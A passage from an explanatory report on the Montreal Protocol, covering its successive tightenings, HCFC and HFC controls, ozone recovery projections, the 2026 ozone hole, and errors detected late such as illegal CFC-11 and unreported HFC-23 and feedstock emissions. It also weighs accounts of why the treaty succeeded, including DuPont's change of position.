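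Two years later in Copenhagen, the parties brought the CFC deadline forward by another four years. By then substitutes were quickly becoming available, and Kaniaru and colleagues report that many businesses complied at no cost or even made money from the change. The 1987 limits had helped create a market for the substitutes, which made stricter limits easier to accept.

### Chlorine under each version

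The 1987 cuts could not stop chlorine levels from rising, because CFCs leave the air slowly. Even at half the emissions of the early 1970s, CFC-12 would eventually have reached about ten times its level at the time. The treaty also let developing countries increase their CFC use for years, and it did not cover carbon tetrachloride or methyl chloroform.

The expert panels told governments in 1989 that the 1987 limits would not stop chlorine from building up in the air. The air then contained about 3 parts per billion of chlorine, and the UNEP synthesis found that this amount would at least double or triple during the next century even if every country obeyed the limits. At 9 parts per billion, which the panels thought possible by about 2050, models predicted ozone losses of up to 4% in the tropics and 4 to 12% at high latitudes. Those models left out the reactions on polar clouds, so the real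 losses could have been larger.

Holding chlorine steady at 3 parts per billion would not have been enough either. Large ozone losses over Antarctica had begun when chlorine reached about 1.5 to 2 parts per billion, so the hole would have returned every spring. The panels advised that, to close it, the world would have to consider ending all emissions of CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, and watch the HCFCs carefully. The discovery of the hole's cause had therefore changed the treaty's aim from only limiting the growth of chlorine to also reducing it.

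NOAA's *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?* compares the successive versions using projections published in 2007. It combines chlorine and bromine into a single measure, with extra weight for bromine:

| Rules in force | Projected chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere |
|---|---|
| No treaty, with emissions growing 3% a year | Almost ten times the 1980 level by the mid-2050s |
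| 1987 terms | Slower growth, but no lasting decline |
| London, 1990 | Slower growth still, but no lasting decline |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | First lasting decline |
| Montreal, 2007 | Faster decline |

Copenhagen was therefore the first revision strong enough to turn the projected rise into a fall. London had required a full phase-out of CFCs but set no binding limits on HCFCs or methyl bromide, which probably explains much of the difference. Even the strictest timetable could not bring an immediate improvement, and in 1990 *Stratospheric ozone depletion and future levels of atmospheric chlorine and bromine* described further increases over the next decade as inevitable. The combined measure of chlorine and bromine peaked in 1998, eleven years after governments signed the treaty.

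These curves are reconstructions, and the no-treaty case depends on the assumed 3% growth. Companies and governments might have cut CFCs without a treaty once they understood the ozone hole. The comparison between the 1987 and 1992 terms is more reliable because it depends mainly on written limits and the known lifetimes of CFCs.

### Methyl bromide and trade licences

The parties found methyl bromide harder to restrict than CFCs. Farmers used it to kill pests in soil, and a replacement that worked for one crop or climate might fail in another. By 1998 alternatives were common enough that the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)398* (1998) proposed a faster phase-out than the treaty required. The Commission still wanted exemptions for farms that would face severe technical or economic difficulties.

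Smugglers could profit from the early end of CFCs in industrial countries, because developing countries could still make them legally and owners of old refrigerators and car air conditioners in richer countries still wanted them. In September 1997 the parties agreed to require licences for imports and exports. In *COM(1998)398* (1998), the European Commission valued export licences because they let officials cross-check information about shipments. A discrepancy between one country's recorded exports and another's recorded imports could point to illegal trade.

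### HCFCs and HFCs

The treaty's early success in replacing CFCs depended partly on HCFCs, which the parties later had to phase out as well. HCFCs do 88 to 98% less damage to ozone than the same mass of CFC-11, according to NOAA. The parties accepted them in 1992 as temporary substitutes and gave developing countries until 2040 to stop using them.

HCFC use then grew much faster than expected. In 1998 the technology panel had forecast world consumption of 163,000 tonnes in 2015. By 2007 it thought the figure could exceed 700,000 tonnes. Economic growth in developing countries explained part of the increase. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, had also made it profitable to produce one of the HCFCs.

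Factories that make HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, also produce HFC-23 as a by-product, which warms the climate about 11,700 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, companies in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23. The credits could be worth up to ten times the cost of destroying it, and more than the HCFC-22 sold for. Companies therefore had reason to make extra HCFC-22 so they could earn credits for destroying the HFC-23.

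In March 2007 nine countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Norway, Micronesia and the United States, submitted six proposals for an earlier phase-out. Developing countries mainly wanted to know whether substitutes existed and who would pay for them. UNEP reported that substitutes were available for almost every use. Funding was harder to settle, because donor governments had expected their payments to the Multilateral Fund to fall as the CFC phase-out neared its end.

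In September 2007, the parties agreed that developing countries would freeze their HCFC use in 2013 instead of 2016, at their average level for 2009 and 2010. Those countries would then cut it by 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 and 97.5% by 2030, keeping the last 2.5% until 2040 to service old equipment. Industrial countries would cut theirs by 75% instead of 65% by 2010. The parties promised help from the fund but left the details for later. The cuts did not cover HCFCs used as feedstock, which the treaty exempts, although feedstock and similar uses accounted for about half of HCFC-22 production.

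HFCs raised a different legal question because they contain no chlorine or bromine and do not deplete ozone. Manufacturers had widely adopted them as the treaty phased out CFCs and HCFCs, and governments had not at first considered their effect on the climate. Micronesia proposed adding HFCs to the treaty in 2009, and the parties agreed in Kigali in 2016. IISD writes that negotiators assured worried countries that protecting ozone remained the treaty's main purpose and that climate benefits were secondary.

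The Kigali Amendment reduces HFCs without ending them. Industrial countries must cut by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, have until 2045 to cut by 80%. India, Pakistan, Iran and several Gulf states have until 2047 to cut by 85%. India's limits start with a freeze in 2028, and its first reduction is due in 2032. Because the parties had to add HFCs by amendment, each country can decide whether to accept the new limits. Zaelke and Osho counted more than 20 countries that had not joined as of October 2026.

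## How well has the treaty worked, and which errors did it miss?

The Montreal Protocol has ended almost all production of the chemicals it bans, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Its worst oversights occurred where governments relied on company reports or old assumptions that nobody checked against atmospheric measurements. Factories in eastern China secretly used newly made CFC-11, plants released far more HFC-23 than countries reported, and exempt chemicals leaked at several times the expected rate. Of these three problems, only the use of new CFC-11 has been largely solved.

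### The phase-out and the recovery dates

The Rwandan news site KT Press puts the worldwide phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%, while Down To Earth (2026), an Indian environmental magazine, puts it at nearly 99%, citing the 2022 scientific assessment. Both figures cover only banned uses. They exclude substances that factories turn into other chemicals, a use the treaty never limited.

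The amount of ozone-depleting substances in the air has fallen much less than their production has. In the Antarctic stratosphere, they peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, gave that estimate in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The decline has lagged production mostly because these substances stay in the atmosphere for so long. Assuming a lifetime of 100 years, about 77% of the CFC-12 in the air in 2000 would still be there in 2026 even if nobody had released any more. Old refrigerators and insulating foam have also kept leaking CFCs.

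Scientists count the ozone layer as recovered when ozone returns to its 1980 level. The 2022 edition of the assessment projected these dates, on the assumption that governments keep their current policies:

| Region | Projected return to 1980 ozone levels |
|---|---|
| Antarctic | About 2066 |
| Arctic | About 2045 |
| Rest of the world | About 2040 |

Ozone outside the polar regions should return to its earlier level before chlorine does, because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone there. This effect does little for Antarctic ozone, which depends mainly on how fast chlorine and bromine decline.

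The full 2026 edition of the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* is due at the end of the year (NOAA, 2026). News reports on the 2026 ozone hole already give a later date for Antarctic recovery, in the 2070s.

### The large ozone hole of 2026

The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because of unusual weather in the stratosphere. It covered an average of 25 million square kilometres at its seasonal height, the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. A year earlier the average was 18.7 million, the fifth smallest since 1992. Chlorine levels change by only about 1% a year, too little to explain a hole a third larger than the previous year's.

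Large-scale waves normally rise from the lower atmosphere and disturb the polar vortex, which lets in warmer air and slows the loss of ozone. Amy Butler, a NOAA scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), said these waves were especially weak in August and September. The vortex therefore stayed large and cold, and chlorine destroyed ozone over a wider area for longer.

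The Antarctic ozone hole was wide but comparatively shallow. Ozone over the South Pole fell to 105 Dobson units on 17 October, compared with the record low there of 92 in October 2006, according to Fakti.bg's *The Ozone Hole over Antarctica Reached a Record Size* (2026). The hole's largest extent, 27.1 million square kilometres on 18 September, was about 90% of the record set in 2000, despite the article's headline.

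Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000. His comparison is more informative than the ranking because it keeps the weather the same and changes only the chemicals. Judging the treaty by single seasons would be misleading, because it would have looked like a success in 2025 and a failure in 2026.

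Other measures also vary from year to year. Newman sees the hole's later formation in recent years as a sign of healing. Yet in 2025 ozone loss began relatively early, in late August, and was still mild. WMO (2026) reported that the mass of missing ozone peaked that year at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010.

### Simulations of a world without the treaty

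In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman and colleagues (2009) made the best-known attempt to work out what the treaty prevented. They assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances kept growing by 3% a year, and used a model in which ozone loss alters temperatures and winds, which then alter the chemistry.

In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The Antarctic hole stops closing in summer, and the Arctic also has large losses. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn have more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

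In the simulation without the treaty, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere barely changes until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years. Rising air cools that layer until ozone-destroying reactions on particles, like those over Antarctica, can begin there. Regulators watching tropical ozone would have had little warning, much as they had little warning of the Antarctic hole.

Nobody can test a simulation of 2065 against observations. In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) avoided part of this problem by simulating past years, using the actual weather and the higher chlorine levels expected without regulation. By 2013 the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger, and in the unusually cold spring of 2011 a deep hole would have formed over the Arctic.

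Paul Young and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to plants in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*. They linked models of ozone, climate, vegetation and the carbon cycle, again with 3% growth. Extra ultraviolet radiation stunts plants, so forests and soils take up less carbon dioxide. Without the treaty, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the last two decades of this century. The carbon dioxide left in the air would have added 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming, on top of the larger warming from the CFCs themselves, which are strong greenhouse gases. The range is wide mostly because it is uncertain how badly ultraviolet radiation harms plants, since experiments have covered few species and far smaller increases in radiation.

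These studies all assume that companies would have kept expanding production whatever happened to the ozone layer. That is hard to believe of a world where people in Europe and North America were getting sunburned in half the usual time. The simulations show how dangerous the chemicals were, but they overstate the treaty's effect if governments would eventually have acted without it.

Estimates of skin cancer add further assumptions about how people live. Harry Slaper and colleagues (1996), in *Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence to examine the Vienna Convention achievements*, compared successive versions of the rules for the United States and north-western Europe:

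| Rules in force | Projected skin cancer incidence |
|---|---|
| No limits | Up to four times the normal rate by 2100 |
| 1987 terms | Up to twice the normal rate by 2100 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | A peak almost 10% above normal around 2060 |

On these figures, the 1987 terms removed about two-thirds of the increase in skin cancer projected for 2100, and the tightening at London and Copenhagen removed most of the rest. Without the tightening, skin cancer rates would still have been rising at the end of the century. The peak in rates comes about sixty years after the worst ozone loss because skin cancer usually develops after decades of ultraviolet exposure.

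Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated in *Skin Cancer Risks Avoided by the Montreal Protocol* (2013) that the treaty would prevent about two million cases of skin cancer a year worldwide by 2030. The EPA calculated in 2020 that it would prevent about 443 million cases and 2.3 million deaths in the United States, counting everyone born between 1890 and 2100. Both calculations assume that without the treaty people would have spent as much time in the sun as they do now, although many would presumably have covered up or stayed indoors.

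### Errors found late

The treaty has been slower to notice mistakes than to strengthen limits on chemicals that governments already knew to be a problem. The three best-documented cases had different outcomes:

| Error | When it began | When scientists exposed it | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CFC-11 production | About 2013 | May 2018, about five years later | Emissions fell back by 2019, about a year after exposure |
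| HFC-23 emissions far above reported levels | About 2015 | January 2020, about five years later | Unresolved after nearly seven more years |
| Feedstock leaks far above the assumed 0.5% | After 2000, as use grew | 2023 to 2026, more than twenty years later | No agreement on controls |

### CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11 was once the standard gas for puffing up rigid insulating foam. Developing countries had to stop making it by 2010, and governments had reported almost no production anywhere since 2006. Its concentration in the air fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast.

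Montzka and colleagues (2018) estimated in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012.

The decline in CFC-11 could have slowed without any new production. Demolition crews might have been breaking up old foam faster, or shifting winds might have been bringing down less of the stratospheric air in which sunlight has already destroyed CFCs. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, high readings of CFC-11 had also begun to coincide with high readings of other industrial gases arriving from eastern Asia. The researchers concluded that changes in the winds could explain part of the slowdown, but that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

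Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11. The companies said it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. The treaty was now phasing out HCFCs, which reduced supplies of the usual replacement and made it more profitable to break the older limit on CFC-11.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where CFC-11 rose briefly whenever the wind blew from polluted regions. They traced the air backwards with weather models and found that the region had released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from Shandong and Hebei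 provinces. That was at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. No one could say where the rest came from, because few stations were close enough to other possible sources to detect it.

Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. In 2021 two groups of scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions, both globally and from eastern China, had fallen by 2019 to about their level before the increase. Enforcement is the most likely explanation given the timing, although the publicity may also have frightened off buyers. Much of the illegal CFC-11 is still sealed in building insulation and will escape over the coming decades.

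The treaty's compliance system, which relies on governments' own figures, missed this production. Scientists detected it with instruments that they ran mainly for research, on islands that happened to be downwind of the provinces where it took place.

### Leaks from feedstock

The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other products, such as plastics and newer refrigerants. Negotiators thought this harmless because little of these substances would remain after the process. They assumed that 0.5% of the amount produced would escape and that production would decline.

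*Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, April 2026) found that both assumptions were wrong. Reported use of these feedstocks rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and the paper put the leakage rate at about 3.6%, seven times the assumed figure. Down To Earth gives 3.6% as the present rate, but the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* describes it as a projection for 2024–2100 if nothing changes.

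The effects of the two errors multiply. A 3.6% leak from the amount used in 2024 would emit about 19 times as much as if use had stayed at its 2000 level and 0.5% had leaked. Real leaks vary by chemical and factory, so this is only a rough guide to how far the original reasoning has failed.

Reimann and colleagues calculated that continued leaks would delay recovery at mid-latitudes by about seven years (range six to eleven), to around 2073. That date is probably when chlorine and bromine would return to their 1980 levels, which takes longer than the return of ozone itself. This would explain why it is later than the 2022 assessment's projection that ozone outside the polar regions will recover by about 2040.

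Scientists had already found part of the problem in 2023, when Luke Western and colleagues reported in *Global increase of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons from 2010 to 2020* that five CFCs with few or no known uses were becoming more common in the air. Some of them probably escaped from factories making HFCs, which had replaced CFCs. By then, feedstock use had been growing for more than twenty years without anyone measuring much of the damage.

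Fixing the error is also harder than closing illegal foam plants, because the factories operate legally and supply chemicals that many industries want. Governments could require better seals and the destruction of waste gases, or restrict the exemption where other processes exist. A working group on feedstock at the parties' meeting in November 2025 could not reach agreement, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a reporting service for environmental talks.

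### The HFC-23 gap

Many makers of HCFC-22 once earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product. As those credits ended, China and India, the main producers of HCFC-22 in the developing world, announced their own measures to cut HFC-23 emissions. Based on their reported figures, world emissions of HFC-23 should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017.

Measurements of the air showed that HFC-23 emissions rose instead. In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Kieran Stanley and colleagues (2020) estimated that 15,900 tonnes escaped in 2018, more than in any earlier year. That equals about 235 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at the Kigali Amendment's value of 14,800 tonnes per tonne of HFC-23; the older value was 11,700. The researchers suggested that factories had not made all the reported cuts, or that someone was making HCFC-22 without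 declaring it.

The feedstock exemption adds to the difficulty because it lets factories keep making HCFC-22, which creates HFC-23 as a by-product. The Kigali Amendment requires only the countries that have ratified it to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment.

The parties asked their Scientific Assessment Panel to investigate. The panel delivered a report in September 2024 and then an update, *SAP Report on HFC 23*, which examined regional emissions and whether some HFC-23 forms in the atmosphere from other gases. That possibility matters for compliance because inspectors could not trace such gas to a leaking factory.

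The disagreement between the measurements and national reports became one of the more contentious subjects at the November 2025 meeting, according to IISD. The Environmental Investigation Agency wrote that emissions remained significantly higher than reported, and governments were still discussing the discrepancy in Kigali a year later. With CFC-11, scientists could trace emissions to two provinces, and China could act against clearly illegal businesses. In this case, the measurements show that the reported total is wrong but not which factories are responsible, and a government can question the estimate instead of admitting a breach.

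### Monitoring and money

The measurements that exposed these errors are at risk. In September 2026 WMO warned that the world was losing its ability to track the long-term recovery, as Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports. The loss is easy to overlook because fewer stations produce fewer alarming readings. Long records like Halley's also cannot be replaced once lost, since a new station would need years of data to show a trend.

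In November 2025, seven and a half years after Montzka's paper on CFC-11, the parties adopted a decision on better regional monitoring. Regional coverage was the main thing they lacked in the CFC-11 case, and much of the increase in emissions could not be traced to any country. But a decision alone does not fund instruments, and WMO's warning came ten months after this one.

Funding is also shrinking for the developing countries that still have to replace HCFCs and HFCs. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. Only $360 million of that is new, and the rest is carried over from earlier contributions. The total is 28% less than the record $965 million for the previous three years. It is also only 41–57% of the $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion that the treaty's technology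 panel estimated was needed, according to an earlier allAfrica article.

The United States argued in 2025 that the last replenishment was too high and that the fund's executive committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it. The size of the carry-over gives that argument some support, because the fund evidently could not spend all it had. But the money may also have gone unspent because small governments lack the staff to prepare projects quickly, in which case their needs have only been postponed. The panel expects them to require another $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in 2030–2032, when many HCFC and HFC limits will be stricter.

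## Did the strategy produce the success, or did favourable circumstances?

Favourable circumstances made a treaty affordable, and the treaty's design explains much of why countries then gave up CFCs so quickly, but neither was enough alone. Few companies made CFCs, and chemists had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, yet governments agreed on no international limits before 1987. The treaty then quickly ended most CFC production, but it worked much more slowly on methyl bromide, which farmers found hard to replace.

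A reader's comment under Roger Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* quotes a former Dutch environment minister, Pieter Winsemius, who counted only 38 CFC producers worldwide and said they could all fit in one room. Scholars agree that having so few producers helped. They disagree about what persuaded governments and companies to act, partly because some are explaining the American position, others the signing of the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and others the tightening afterwards.

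### Scientists and diplomats

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas credits an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and officials in several countries who understood the problem the same way and wanted regulation. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, he argues that its members gathered evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and gained control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Their most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, because this changed the situation every other government and company faced.

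This explanation fits the American case better than the British one. British scientists discovered the ozone hole, but their government opposed strict limits until after the treaty. So good science and access to officials were not enough when a government had other reasons to resist.

Benedick, the chief American negotiator, emphasised diplomacy and American leadership. *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (Grundmann, 2012) summarises his account, in which officials from the EPA, NASA, NOAA, the State Department and UNEP joined scientists in promoting strong controls despite White House resistance. The Americans proposed a 95% cut, the Europeans proposed a freeze, and the 50% cut was a compromise. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan to seek at least a 50% cut and the virtual elimination of the chemicals. At a hearing that May, Senator John Chafee asked Benedick whether Chafee's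 CFC bills had helped the negotiations, and Benedick said they had.

The diplomats were also lucky, because political changes they had not caused gave them opportunities to use their skill. Haas explains that a committee of the past, present and future chairs of Europe's environment ministers drafted the European Community's position, and that the chair rotated every six months. After Britain left this committee, the other countries could support stricter limits, although Britain could still block them in the full committee. Grundmann adds that European resistance weakened after the Greens entered the West German parliament.

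### The American cost-benefit case

Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) argues that the United States supported the treaty because it expected to gain far more than it would pay. In 1987 the Office of Management and Budget opposed strong controls, while the EPA favoured them. The President's Council of Economic Advisers then found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth much more than the controls would cost, by either the EPA's estimate or industry's. Benedick called this study "a major break" in the dispute.

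EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) gives the most detailed figures. It counts benefits to Americans born before 2075 and costs up to that year, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| Rule | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide CFC freeze | 3,314 | 7 | 3,307 |
| Worldwide 50% CFC cut | 3,488 | 13 | 3,475 |
| Worldwide 80% CFC cut | 3,553 | 22 | 3,531 |
| Montreal terms (50% CFC cut and halon freeze) | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
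| Montreal terms, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

The EPA assumed that without controls CFC use would grow until 2050 and about half of the ozone layer would be gone by 2100. From this it projected 3.7 million extra skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2075, and assigned a standard monetary value to each death avoided. It valued the avoided cancers at up to $3.5 trillion. Preventing cataracts, harm to crops, fish and plastics, and damage to ports from rising seas added at most about $60 billion.

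Nearly the whole case therefore rested on skin cancer deaths, many of them generations away. Sunstein notes that analysts also marked down future benefits at a relatively low rate (the discount rate), which gave those distant deaths more weight. But the conclusion did not depend on precise numbers. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, they would still have exceeded $65 billion, its highest cost estimate for the strictest option.

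The choice of end date also had a large effect. Sunstein adapts a 1997 Canadian study that put worldwide costs at $235 billion and benefits at about $1.1 trillion. The study counted 333,500 avoided skin cancer deaths worldwide, less than a tenth of the number the EPA projected for Americans alone, probably in large part because it stopped at 2060.

Even acting alone, the United States would have gained $1,352 billion. Sunstein concludes that the country did not face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by refusing to cut, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cut. But acting alone would mostly have bought time:

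| Year | Ozone loss without controls | United States acting alone | With the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The treaty offered Americans 2.6 times the benefits of acting alone for the same cost, which explains why the United States pressed other countries to join even though it would have profited without them.

However, the EPA completed this analysis on 1 August 1988, nearly eleven months after the signing, and had published a preliminary version only in December 1987. Neither version could have guided the negotiators, so Sunstein's explanation depends on how much influence the Council of Economic Advisers' earlier study had. Grundmann denies that cost-benefit analysis was decisive and says the treaty came about despite Reagan's long resistance. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the administration was divided. The Council's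 study could have weakened the treaty's opponents even though the treaty's supporters had begun their campaign for other reasons.

In response to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable. His objection is stronger against using it for future decisions than against Sunstein's historical account, which depends only on officials having believed the results.

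The EPA's figures also do little to explain why the United States insisted on more than a freeze. A freeze alone, which the Europeans had proposed, would have delivered 93% of the treaty's net benefits. Going further was still worthwhile, since it added $261 billion in benefits for $14 billion in costs, but the figures supported having some limit far more strongly than choosing the treaty's.

Britain's opposition to controls is harder for Sunstein to explain, because many of its people also had fair skin and stood to benefit from fewer cancers. He attributes the opposition to the influence of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest CFC producers, and to the value of CFC exports. This suggests that producers' profits sometimes mattered more than the costs and benefits to the country as a whole.

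### Trade rules, technical panels and experiments

The economist Scott Barrett gives more credit to the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members. Sunstein notes that Barrett was particularly concerned about leakage, the risk that production would move from countries with limits to countries without them. DuPont warned of the same risk. The restrictions also became more powerful as more countries joined, because each new member left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers.

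Trade restrictions help explain why membership became almost universal, but they were not sufficient alone. China and India, for example, held out for financial help. Large countries that could supply their own markets had less to fear from losing access to foreign ones.

Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, credits the expert panels with much of the progress after 1987. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, he rejects the idea that ozone was simply an easy problem, because the 1979 studies badly underestimated how far companies could cut their use of CFCs.

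Parson points out that studying a technology, unlike studying the atmosphere, can change what is possible. Panel members from industry found new ways to replace CFCs and encouraged other companies to adopt them. Companies consistently cut their use faster than the treaty required, and the panels' estimates of what was feasible usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. The panels began work after governments signed the treaty, so they cannot explain the signing, but they help explain why tightening the treaty was so much easier than negotiating it.

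In *Fixing the Climate*, which the International Science Council (2022) summarises, Charles Sabel and David Victor argue that the negotiators agreed on little at first and left many details open, so chemical companies and local regulators had to work out solutions together. Regular monitoring helped the parties learn which experiments worked. Countries that fell short received help before punishment, which gave them room to learn from failure.

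*Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*, for example, describes a military centre, the AGMC, that cleaned parts for missile guidance systems. The parts fit together with gaps of one to five thousandths of a millimetre, so even a tiny residue could make a missile less accurate. By testing gentler cleaning methods, the centre found a solution that diplomats in Montreal could hardly have specified, and it almost eliminated its dependence on ozone-depleting chemicals.

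Parson emphasises what companies gained by sharing expertise, while Sabel and Victor emphasise that nobody knew the solutions in advance. Neither easily explains why methyl bromide took much longer to phase out under the same treaty and technical panels. Good institutions could speed up the search for alternatives, but their results still depended on how hard each chemical was to replace.

### DuPont's decisions, 1986–88

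DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s. In 1975 it promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed that they significantly threatened health or the environment (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). But it argued against restrictions for the next decade and helped organise the industry alliance that fought the EPA's 1980 production cap.

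In June 1986 DuPont environmental manager Joseph Steed and atmospheric scientist Mack McFarland began to reassess the evidence. By then, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the sales lost when Americans gave up CFC sprays. In almost every scenario they tested, further growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. They advised holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. That September DuPont publicly supported international limits, after the alliance announced its own change of position.

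DuPont said it had followed the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that its commercial interests were also essential. CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, and the two main products, CFC-11 and CFC-12, had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors could afford the plants needed to make them or had the chemical expertise. Because coolant was only a small part of the price of a refrigerator, manufacturers could absorb the increase. But they would not buy the substitutes while cheap CFCs remained available, so the market for substitutes depended on regulation.

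Brigitte Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, rules out the simpler explanation that new managers changed the company's direction. Expiring patents don't explain DuPont's decision to abandon CFCs either, because the patents had already expired in the 1940s.

On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to a campaign group's report, *Du Pont*. The Ozone Trends Panel released its summary on 15 March, and later that month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

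DuPont's prospects for selling substitutes can hardly have changed much in those few weeks, while the evidence clearly grew stronger. This supports the company's claim that it followed the science. But the panel's report also made stricter regulation much more likely, so a company interested only in profit might have made the same decision.

The announcement carried some risk, because DuPont's substitutes were not ready. The company warned that buildings with sealed windows might have to be redesigned to let in fresh air if new air-conditioning equipment was late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

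DuPont's earlier behaviour is harder to explain by science alone. The company opposed further controls in 1980, when forecasts of ozone loss were at their highest. A teaching case from the business school INSEAD (2026) still includes the question of why the company did not act in the early 1970s. Scientific evidence and the threat of regulation best explain when DuPont changed course, while its commercial interests better explain why it could accept the change and what rules it wanted. It wanted international limits, with 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs instead of the ten that the EPA preferred.

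### What later evidence did to Singer's doubts

Singer still doubted the case against CFCs in early 1990, after the Antarctic flights and the Ozone Trends Panel. He thought scientists had neglected natural sources of chlorine, such as volcanoes and sea salt, and suspected that the reported worldwide ozone decline was only a product of the statistical analysis. He also argued that climatic conditions now controlled the ozone hole, so it would not disappear even if companies stopped making CFCs.

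Later measurements contradicted the first two doubts. By 1992, scientists had found ozone losses in spring and summer as well as winter, which made a statistical error much less plausible. Ozone-depleting substances in the stratosphere began to decline after governments restricted production, which would not have happened if volcanoes and sea salt had been the main sources of chlorine.

Singer was partly right about the ozone hole, because weather strongly affects its size each year and the hole could not close soon after CFC production stopped. But he was wrong that its future did not depend on CFC releases, since chlorine levels have to fall before it can close permanently.

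He was also right to criticise a congressional witness who had linked the newly discovered hole to rising melanoma rates in the United States. Melanoma usually appears decades after exposure to ultraviolet light, and its rate had been rising for about 50 years. The witness's evidence was weak, though scientists later confirmed the danger on other grounds.

### Whether substitutes came before the rules

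Pielke argues that substitutes and regulation advanced together. He quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called it a "chicken-and-egg situation": companies would not develop substitutes without regulation, but many people would not accept regulation without the promise of substitutes. The history of HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners, supports this:

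- In 1976 DuPont identified HFC-134a as a possible replacement.
- In 1980 it patented a way to make the chemical, and the EPA proposed its production cap.
- In the early 1980s the threat of regulation faded, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.
- In 1986 industry acknowledged that it could develop substitutes within about five years.
- Around the signing of the treaty in 1987, DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives.
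- In March 1988 HFC-134a still needed at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

Chemists had therefore found the compound before the rules were made, but companies turned it into a commercial product afterwards. Accounts differ on how much progress DuPont had made on substitutes by 1986. According to Sunstein, significant progress on substitutes apparently led American industry to change its position. Maxwell and Briscoe call DuPont's progress limited, while European producers suspected a secret breakthrough. Years of testing were still needed in 1988, which suggests that DuPont had a promising candidate but no finished product.

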